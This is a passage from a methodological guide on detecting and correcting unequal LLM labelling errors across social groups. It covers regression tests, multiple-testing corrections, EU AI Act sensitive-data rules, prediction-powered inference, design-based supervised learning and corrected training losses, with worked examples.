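When a dataset records several characteristics of each person, a regression can test them all at once. An early example is *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), which studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about parents' hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 then coded English machine translations of the answers, using detailed definitions and worked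 examples.

For each of 19 codes, the researchers ran a regression of this form:

LLM label − reference label = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × refugee + *b*₂ × female + … + remainder

The other characteristics included age, education, income and experience of trauma. *F*-tests showed that all the characteristics together predicted each LLM's errors better than chance on many of the codes. For small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels, they did so on only one code, about what chance alone would produce in 19 tests at the 5% threshold.

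The errors changed some conclusions. In the sociologists' labels, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child, but with ChatGPT's labels the estimated difference was negative and not significant. ChatGPT's labels also suggested that parents more often had low ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' labels did not support. The LLMs applied most of the codes too often. Secular aspirations were 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the human labels but about three times as common in ChatGPT's. These are old models, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about current LLMs, but the test works with any model.

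This regression mixes differences in error rates with differences in how common hate is, and the two may need different remedies. If hate is more common in one group, an LLM with equal error rates for both groups will still overstate their hateful shares by different amounts, as the previous section showed, and the regression will show a difference. It can also fail to detect unequal error rates if false positives and false negatives cancel out within each group. Running the regression separately on real positives and real negatives avoids both errors. The original version is still suitable for comparing only the groups' averages.

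### Searching for weak regions

Researchers who don't know which groups to compare can use software to cluster items with similar wording, then check the accuracy of the labels in each cluster. Thapaliya and colleagues used this method to find where an LLM mislabelled items in networks. Without any data about the writers, it can reveal a dialect phrase or topic that causes labelling errors.

The worst cluster will look bad by chance even when the LLM is equally accurate on all of them. If an LLM is 90% accurate everywhere and the researcher checks 50 items from each of 20 clusters, the worst will typically show an accuracy of about 82%. Checking a fresh sample from that cluster will show whether the weakness is real. The search may also miss a group whose members write like everyone else, and someone still has to read the items in a weak cluster to tell whether it corresponds to a social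 group.

### Why the cheaper checks aren't enough

Overall agreement with human labels hides errors in small groups, as the 94.0% accuracy did in the 10,000-post example. Xu and colleagues add that a single score doesn't show how serious the errors are or how many come from an ambiguous task. They propose a second round of human labelling, which would be more useful if researchers repeated it for each group. If new judges mislabel 3% of A's posts and 15% of B's, B's posts are harder for people too, or the judges don't know B's dialect well enough.

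An LLM's confidence can be accurate on average but misleading for every group. In the example, 64% of posts labeled "hateful" are hateful. An LLM that reported 64% confidence in each of those labels would appear perfectly calibrated, even though 71% of them are correct for group A and 33% for group B. Lu and Smith also found that replacing an LLM's least certain labels did little to improve a student model.

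Agreement between LLMs is a poor check on labels when the LLMs use the same misleading clue. Karr and colleagues found 117 texts that at least three of their six LLMs wrongly marked as opposing housing or shelters nearby. The human judges had given that label to only 42 texts. Even if three or more LLMs had also marked all 42, at most 26% of the labels they agreed on would have been correct. The false positives contained question marks more than three times as often as texts that the LLMs correctly left unmarked, so the LLMs may have been treating questions as opposition.

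### Testing many groups at once

Twenty independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm when no real differences exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests a *p*-value must be below 0.005 to count as significant. The correction makes any false alarm unlikely, but it also makes real gaps easier to miss.

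The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank × 0.05 / the number of tests. Every result up to the last one at or below its limit counts as significant. Suppose the four smallest of ten *p*-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for those four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the first three are significant. Only the smallest would be significant under Bonferroni.

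A result that isn't significant may just reflect a small sample. Mehrotra and colleagues ran 21 tests of whether LLM error differed between groups of raters, leaving out groups with fewer than 30 ratings. None was significant after a Bonferroni correction. As a rough guide, a test at that threshold with 30 items in each of two groups would detect a difference between 90% and 70% accuracy only about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence that error rates were equal across groups. When missing a problem would be serious, it makes sense to screen first with a less strict correction and then label more items from any group that looks worse.

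### When nobody recorded the groups

Often the dataset doesn't record who wrote the items. Researchers can ask a sample of the writers, which is slow but gives the best data. They can also infer a person's group from a name, but the name-classification study by Pipal and colleagues shows how unreliable that can be. Wrong group labels usually make a gap look smaller, as they did with party registration in that study. For dialect bias, it may be better to classify the text itself, since the LLM reacts to the wording.

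Privacy law is another obstacle, because a company can't compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing some people's ethnicity, which European law treats as sensitive. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines this conflict under the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers have since changed the relevant rules.

Article 10 of the Act covers the data that companies use to develop "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and exam grading. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, lists annotation and labelling among the steps that companies must manage properly. Companies must look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent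 possible, free of errors". Article 10 sets no minimum sample size for a group and no maximum gap in error rates between groups, so companies have to justify their own choices.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The original date for the listed uses was August 2, 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

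*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the permission to use sensitive data from Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act to a new Article 4a. The permission used to cover only developers of high-risk AI systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems, on the grounds that harmful bias can arise in those cases too, for example in tools that assess applications for public permits. Article 4a is in a part of the Act that already applies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

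According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the permission applies only if the sensitive data are strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The organisation must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on sharing could make it hard to send data on people's ethnicity to an outside auditor or LLM provider. Article 4a does not require the newly included organisations to check for bias. Gender and age are not on the list of sensitive categories, so checks that use only those don't need this permission, though ordinary data-protection law still applies.

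### Accepting, restricting or rejecting the labels

Before looking at the results, the researcher should set limits for each intended use, such as the lowest acceptable true positive rate in any group and the largest acceptable gaps in false positives and coverage. The decision then depends on the 95% intervals:

- Accept the labels for that use if every interval lies within its limit.
- Reject them for that use if any interval lies entirely beyond its limit.
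- If an interval crosses its limit, label more items. Until the answer is clear, restrict the labels to groups and uses that pass, and have people label the rest.

The true gap between groups may be too large to accept even when the measured gap is statistically insignificant. With 200 items per group and 90% accuracy in both, the confidence interval around a measured gap of zero extends about six percentage points each way. A researcher who can tolerate a gap of only five points would need more items. A large effect in the matched-text test is also a reason to collect more human labels before accepting the model's labels, even if the error rates look equal.

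Suppose the platform in the 10,000-post example wants to remove flagged posts automatically and will accept a gap of at most five points between the two groups' false positive rates. It samples 200 posts at random from each group, and the LLM flags seven of the 180 harmless posts from group A and 36 of the 180 from group B. The gap is 16 points, with an interval from about 10 to 23, so the platform should reject the labels for automatic removal. It might still use them to choose posts for human moderators to read. That use depends mainly on how many hateful posts the LLM misses, and 20 hateful posts per group are too few to estimate this.

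## Correcting unequal errors with a limited number of human labels

The human labels that reveal unequal error rates can also help correct the errors, but the method depends on how the LLM's labels will be used. A researcher estimating what share of group B's posts are hateful needs only the average error in that group. A developer training a student model has a harder problem, because they need either to know which posts have wrong labels or to use a training method that allows for the errors.

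### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known way to correct an estimate is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from an older technique in survey statistics. The LLM labels every item and human judges label a random sample. Counting "hateful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the researcher calculates

corrected estimate = average LLM label + average of (human label − LLM label) in the sample

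In the 10,000-post example, the LLM labels 14.0% of posts as hateful. Apart from sampling error, the share of sampled posts that humans label as hateful will be 4.0 percentage points lower than the LLM's share. Subtracting this difference from 14.0% gives the correct overall rate of 10%, but it doesn't give the correct rate for each group.

| | LLM's labels | One correction for all posts | Separate corrections |
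|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.6% | 8.6% | 10% |
| Group B | 27.0% | 23.0% | 10% |
| All posts | 14.0% | 10% | 10% |

A single correction subtracts the same amount from both groups, so the false gap between them stays at 14.4 points. More human labels would not narrow the gap, because they would only make the estimate of the average error more precise. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) shows this problem in experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one. The remedy is to calculate a separate correction for each group. The paper finds this advice largely absent from the literature on PPI.

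The method also requires the sample to represent the posts it corrects. If the provider updates the LLM after it has labelled the sample but before it labels the rest, the correction may be wrong.

### Why group B's estimate stays less certain

With *n* human labels and *N* LLM labels, the 95% margin of error for a PPI estimate is about

1.96 × √(variance of (LLM label − human label) / *n* + variance of LLM label / *N*)

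*N* is usually large, so the margin depends mainly on how much the LLM and the judges disagree. In group B they disagree so often that the interval would be about a third wider than if the researcher used only the human labels.

Weighting the LLM's labels solves this problem. The researcher multiplies every LLM label in the formula by a number λ, where 1 gives ordinary PPI and 0 ignores the LLM. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. In the example, the best weights are about 0.70 for group A and 0.32 for group B. With those weights, 200 human labels from group A are as informative as about 500 would be without the LLM, but 200 from group B, which the LLM labels worse, are only as informative as about 260.

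Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, recommend a separate correction and weight for each part of a dataset. They prove that, in large samples, this makes an estimated average at least as precise as ordinary weighted PPI does. They also work out how many human labels each part should get for a precise overall average. Group B would get only about 54 of 400 labels, because it wrote a tenth of the posts. A researcher who needs a good estimate for B should set B's sample size directly, as the previous section described.

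Researchers can sometimes get more from an LLM's labels by keeping the probability it assigns to each possible label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that using all the probabilities instead of only the most likely label can affect the precision of a corrected regression.

### Design-based supervised learning

Basic PPI assumes that every post had the same chance of getting a human label. Suppose judges label 200 posts from each group and the researcher pools them. Because half the sample comes from group B, the human labels average 9.8 points below the LLM's, so the "corrected" overall rate is 4.2% instead of 10%.

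Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced design-based supervised learning (DSL), which uses each post's known chance of selection, π. DSL replaces the label with a "pseudo-outcome":

- For a post with a human label, it is prediction + (human label − prediction) / π.
- For any other post, it is the prediction alone.

The prediction can be the LLM's label itself. More often, a small model learns to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other information. The researcher splits the data into parts and makes the predictions for each part with a model trained on human labels from the other parts, so that no post's own human label affects its prediction.

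If judges label 200 of B's 1,000 posts, π is 0.2, and they will see about one of every five harmless posts that the LLM wrongly flags as hateful. The post they see gets a pseudo-outcome of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.2 = −4, while the other four keep a value of 1. The five values add up to zero, the true number of hateful posts among them. Researchers can average the pseudo-outcomes within each group to correct each group's estimate separately, and can also use them as the outcome in a regression.

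Every post must have a nonzero chance of being selected for human labeling. If judges read only the posts that the LLM flagged, they can't find out how much hate it missed. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that PPI and DSL need no assumptions about the LLM's errors when the selection probabilities are known, so they work even if the LLM repeats the same mistake throughout a dialect. BIRDiE, the method for estimating racial gaps from names, needs no human labels but relies on an assumption about surnames.

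Egami and colleagues show why correction matters even when the labeller is accurate. In their simulation, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also used an older open model, Flan-UL2, to estimate how common each category was in 17 real datasets. The table gives results for three of these datasets, with 100 human labels each. The last two columns show the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

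| Task | LLM accuracy | Bias of LLM labels alone | Error, human labels alone | Error, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech, six categories | 35.9% | 9.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

DSL removed almost all the bias in each case, even when the LLM was little better than chance. But when the LLM was that inaccurate, its labels added almost nothing to the 100 human ones. On misinformation, where the LLM was more accurate, its labels helped about as much as 35 extra human labels would have.

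Neither DSL nor PPI is always better. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that DSL's performance depended on the dataset. On one misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than PPI at every sample size, and the researchers could not identify why.

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If the judges also misread half of the 180 harmless posts that the LLM wrongly flags in group B, the corrected estimate for B will be 19%, not 10%. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adds a second correction for such errors, based on a random subset of labels that someone else reviews. This helps only if the reviewers understand B's dialect better than the first judges did.

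### Sending more human labelling to weak groups

Mehrotra and colleagues developed a method called perspective-driven inference, which collects more human labels where the LLM's errors seem largest. The groups in their study are groups of raters, not writers. The aim is to estimate the average rating that, for example, people aged 50 or over would give a set of texts for politeness. Each task had 1,000 ratings, and the method could use only 200 of them:

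1. The LLM rates every text.
2. The researcher collects 100 human ratings at random.
3. A model learns from these to predict the LLM's squared error from the rater's age, gender and other characteristics.
4. The researcher collects the other 100 ratings in three batches, mostly from the kinds of rater for whom the predicted error is largest. A tenth of the selection probability is spread evenly so that no one is excluded. The error model learns from each new batch.
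5. The researcher applies weighted PPI within each group, giving each rating a weight based on its chance of selection.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared this adaptive sampling with choosing all 200 ratings at random. The table gives the average error in percentage points over 20 trials with GPT-5.2.

| Age of raters | Politeness: random / adaptive | Offensiveness: random / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
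| 18–34 | 2.9 / 5.5 | 2.4 / 7.3 |
| 35–49 | 2.5 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 5.6 |
| 50 and over | 13.6 / 11.2 | 5.6 / 5.2 |
| Average of the three | 6.4 / 7.1 | 3.9 / 6.0 |

For raters aged 50 or over, random and adaptive sampling both had far lower error on offensiveness than GPT-5.2 alone, whose error was at least 24.5 points whatever the prompt. On politeness, GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt had an error of 11.5 points, lower than that of random sampling and almost as low as that of adaptive sampling.

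Adaptive sampling slightly improved the estimates for the oldest group but made those for both younger groups much worse. It collected an average of 12.2 politeness ratings from people aged 50 or over instead of 9.2, and 25.8 offensiveness ratings instead of 21.6. The improvement is roughly what those extra ratings alone would produce. The younger groups lost only one or two ratings each, so a smaller sample can't explain their larger errors. The likely cause is that uneven selection gives some ratings much more weight than others. A fixed quota for each group, filled at random, would probably improve the oldest group's estimates with less harm to the other groups' estimates.

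The method also needs the LLM's error to differ between groups, and often it doesn't. In three more datasets, covering irony, sarcasm and hate speech about Brexit, none of the 21 tests mentioned in the previous section found a significant difference. Across groups, error rates ranged from 15% to 23% for hate speech and from 23% to 39% for the other two datasets. Mehrotra and colleagues tried adaptive sampling only on the sarcasm data, where the LLM's error rate was 38% for Black raters and 23% to 30% for other ethnic groups. The method collected 38% more ratings from Black raters, but their average error fell only from 8.7 to 8.2 points. The average over all ethnic groups rose from 8.6 to 9.5. Random sampling was better for every gender and age group.

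In simulations, adaptive sampling helped most when the small group made up less than 10% of the data and the LLM's error rate was over 20 percentage points higher for that group. In their main text, Mehrotra and colleagues recommend the method when people can label at least 20% of the data, but in an appendix they report the largest gains when people label only a small share. It makes sense to start with a random sample from each group and switch to adaptive sampling only if the LLM's error rates clearly differ between groups.

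### False positives and missed effects

Correction can also hide real differences between groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* measured this on 37 labelling tasks from published datasets. The researchers used 13 million labels from 18 LLMs to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported.

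The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures average the error rates for hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the wrong conclusions involved borderline results.

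Random labels created a false difference in only 8% of cases, because they mostly make the groups look alike. GPT-4o did so three times as often, which suggests that its errors differed between the groups of texts, as they do between A and B. On one task, even an LLM with an F1 score of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time. Yet *Large Language Model Hacking* found that 48 of the 85 papers recommending LLM annotation disregarded validation.

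The researchers then tested ways of using human labels. Mixing them with uncorrected LLM labels still gave false positives 30% to 38% of the time. With 100 human labels and no LLM, the rate was about 10%. DSL also greatly reduced false positives, and a related method called confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrected methods missed real effects more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

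In the 10,000-post example, the uncorrected labels produce a false gap of 14.4 points between groups A and B. The gap is about ten standard errors from zero, so it looks certain. Correcting it with 200 human labels per group and the best weights removes the false gap but leaves a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a researcher would miss a real gap of that size about half the time.

With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels worked best on average, but still led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. Weighted PPI can do worse than human labels alone because its guarantee of doing at least as well depends on the right weight, which researchers have to estimate. DSL relies on a prediction model trained on the same few labels. In some of these datasets, 1,000 labels also covered more than half the texts, so LLM labels could add little. Correction should be more useful when people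 can label only a tiny share of the data and the LLM is fairly accurate.

### Training a student with a corrected loss

PPI and DSL can't produce training labels, because they don't identify which of B's flagged posts are harmless. Wang and colleagues instead change the loss function, the penalty that a student model tries to minimise during training. Let *L*(hateful) be the usual penalty for a prediction if the post's label is "hateful", and *L*(harmless) the penalty if it is "harmless". As before, *ε*⁺ is the share of hateful posts that the annotator model misses and *ε*⁻ is the share of harmless posts that it flags. The corrected penalties are:

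- For the label "hateful", [(1 − *ε*⁻) × *L*(hateful) − *ε*⁺ × *L*(harmless)] / (1 − *ε*⁺ − *ε*⁻)
- For the label "harmless", [(1 − *ε*⁺) × *L*(harmless) − *ε*⁻ × *L*(hateful)] / (1 − *ε*⁺ − *ε*⁻)

Each group has its own error rates. In group B, *ε*⁺ is 0.1 and *ε*⁻ is 0.2, so the penalty is 1.14 × *L*(hateful) − 0.14 × *L*(harmless) for a post labeled hateful and 1.29 × *L*(harmless) − 0.29 × *L*(hateful) for a post labeled harmless. Of B's harmless posts, 20% are labeled hateful and 80% are labeled harmless. When the penalties are averaged over these posts, the *L*(hateful) terms cancel out, leaving exactly *L*(harmless), the penalty that correct labels would give.

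With enough data, the student's probability for a type of post then approaches

(*s* − *ε*⁻) / (1 − *ε*⁺ − *ε*⁻)

where *s* is the share of such posts that the LLM labels hateful. This makes the most difference to borderline posts. A student with the ordinary loss would flag a type of post in B's style if more than 43% of such posts were really hateful, but the threshold in A's style would be 53%. The corrected loss makes it 50% for both.

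Wang and colleagues tested the method on data with artificial label errors. They required every classifier to satisfy equalized odds on its training data and adjusted that requirement when they used the corrected loss. The adjustment relies on the doubtful assumption discussed in the section on fairness tests, and the results don't show how much of the effect comes from the adjustment and how much from the loss. Each cell gives the largest real gap between groups in true or false positive rates, then accuracy, both in percent.

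| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Corrected, true error rates | Corrected, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 8.4 / 76.1 | 1.5 / 81.2 | 1.4 / 76.0 |
| Arrests, four groups | 12.9 / 53.7 | 0.9 / 65.7 | 2.5 / 58.8 |
| Violent crime, four groups | 7.2 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 53.1 | 7.8 / 55.4 |
| German credit | 2.7 / 70.5 | 11.8 / 68.5 | 11.1 / 71.5 |

The correction worked well on the first two datasets but made the gap much worse on German credit, perhaps because that dataset has only 1,000 records. The correction can also do harm when there is little to correct. When Wang and colleagues applied it to Adult without adding any errors, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and the gap rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points. With errors in 10% of the women's labels, the gap rose from 3.9 to 5.2 points.

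The subtraction in the formulas creates another risk. When a post is labelled "harmless", a student model can keep lowering the corrected penalty for that post by becoming more certain of the label, and under the usual logarithmic loss the penalty has no lower bound. A large network that memorises individual posts could lower its penalty this way instead of learning the task.

### When the error rates are wrong

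Wang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in the estimated error rates add at most a proportionally small amount to the training loss. With a larger mistake, such as using the overall false positive rate of 5.6% for everyone, the student still learns to give B's harmless posts a 17% probability of being hateful, compared with 20% without correction. If a developer instead overestimates B's false positive rate at 30%, the student will flag a type of post only when more than 57% of such posts are hateful, so it will miss some hate.

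Error rates that vary within a group are a bigger problem. Suppose again that B's false flags all fall on posts with a particular phrase. The LLM labels 90% of the posts containing the phrase as hateful, although only 9% of them are. Using B's average error rates, the formula changes the 90% to (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 100%, so the correction makes the student predict hate with even more confidence when it sees the phrase.

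Using separate error rates for posts with the phrase would not solve this, because the LLM flags 90% of both the hateful and the harmless ones. The formula's denominator is therefore zero, and the LLM's labels contain no information about which of these posts are hateful.

Wang and colleagues estimated error rates without human labels by training a classifier on the noisy labels and counting how often it confidently contradicted them. That can work for random errors, but a classifier that has learned to treat B's phrase as hate will agree with the wrong labels. Developers who use LLM labels therefore need enough human labels from each class to measure the error rates.

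### Relabelling or adding new human labels

Developers can also use human labels directly as training data. There seems to be no published comparison of relabelling a weak group's existing posts with adding new ones, but the example shows what each would do. Suppose judges can label 270 posts by members of B, the same number that the LLM flagged.

| Use of 270 human labels | Wrong labels among B's posts | Posts with the phrase labelled "hateful" |
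|---|---|---|
| None | 190 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Relabel the flagged posts | 10 of 1,000 | 8% |
| Relabel posts at random | about 139 of 1,000 | about 68% |
| Add new posts with human labels | about 190 of 1,270 | about 73% |

Relabelling the flagged posts is by far the best choice here because two-thirds of B's flags are wrong. In the other two cases, most posts with the phrase still have the label "hateful", so the student model would keep flagging them. If the LLM's main fault were missing hate, judges would need to read the posts it hadn't flagged. Choosing posts by the LLM's uncertainty is less promising, since replacing its least certain labels did little to improve Lu and Smith's student models. In networks, using regional reliability scores to decide which labels to replace added only about half a point of accuracy.

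In a much larger dataset, judges can't relabel every flagged post. If they choose posts with the phrase at random, they must relabel about half of them before most have the right label. It would take less work to discard the LLM's labels for those posts and train on human labels alone. Among 50 such posts, about 45 would be harmless, which might be enough to stop the student from treating the phrase as hate.

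Developers can also try to improve the LLM's labels before training a student. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, using a human-labelled sample to choose the best of 18 models reduced the rate of wrong conclusions by about four percentage points, compared with always using GPT-4o. Adding human-labelled examples to the prompt sometimes helps much more. In tests by Mehrotra and colleagues, doing so reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's average error on offensiveness from 28.9 points to 5.3, but raised GPT-5.2's error on politeness for raters aged 50 or over from 11.5 points to 16.3. Developers should therefore check each group again, on fresh human labels, after changing a prompt.
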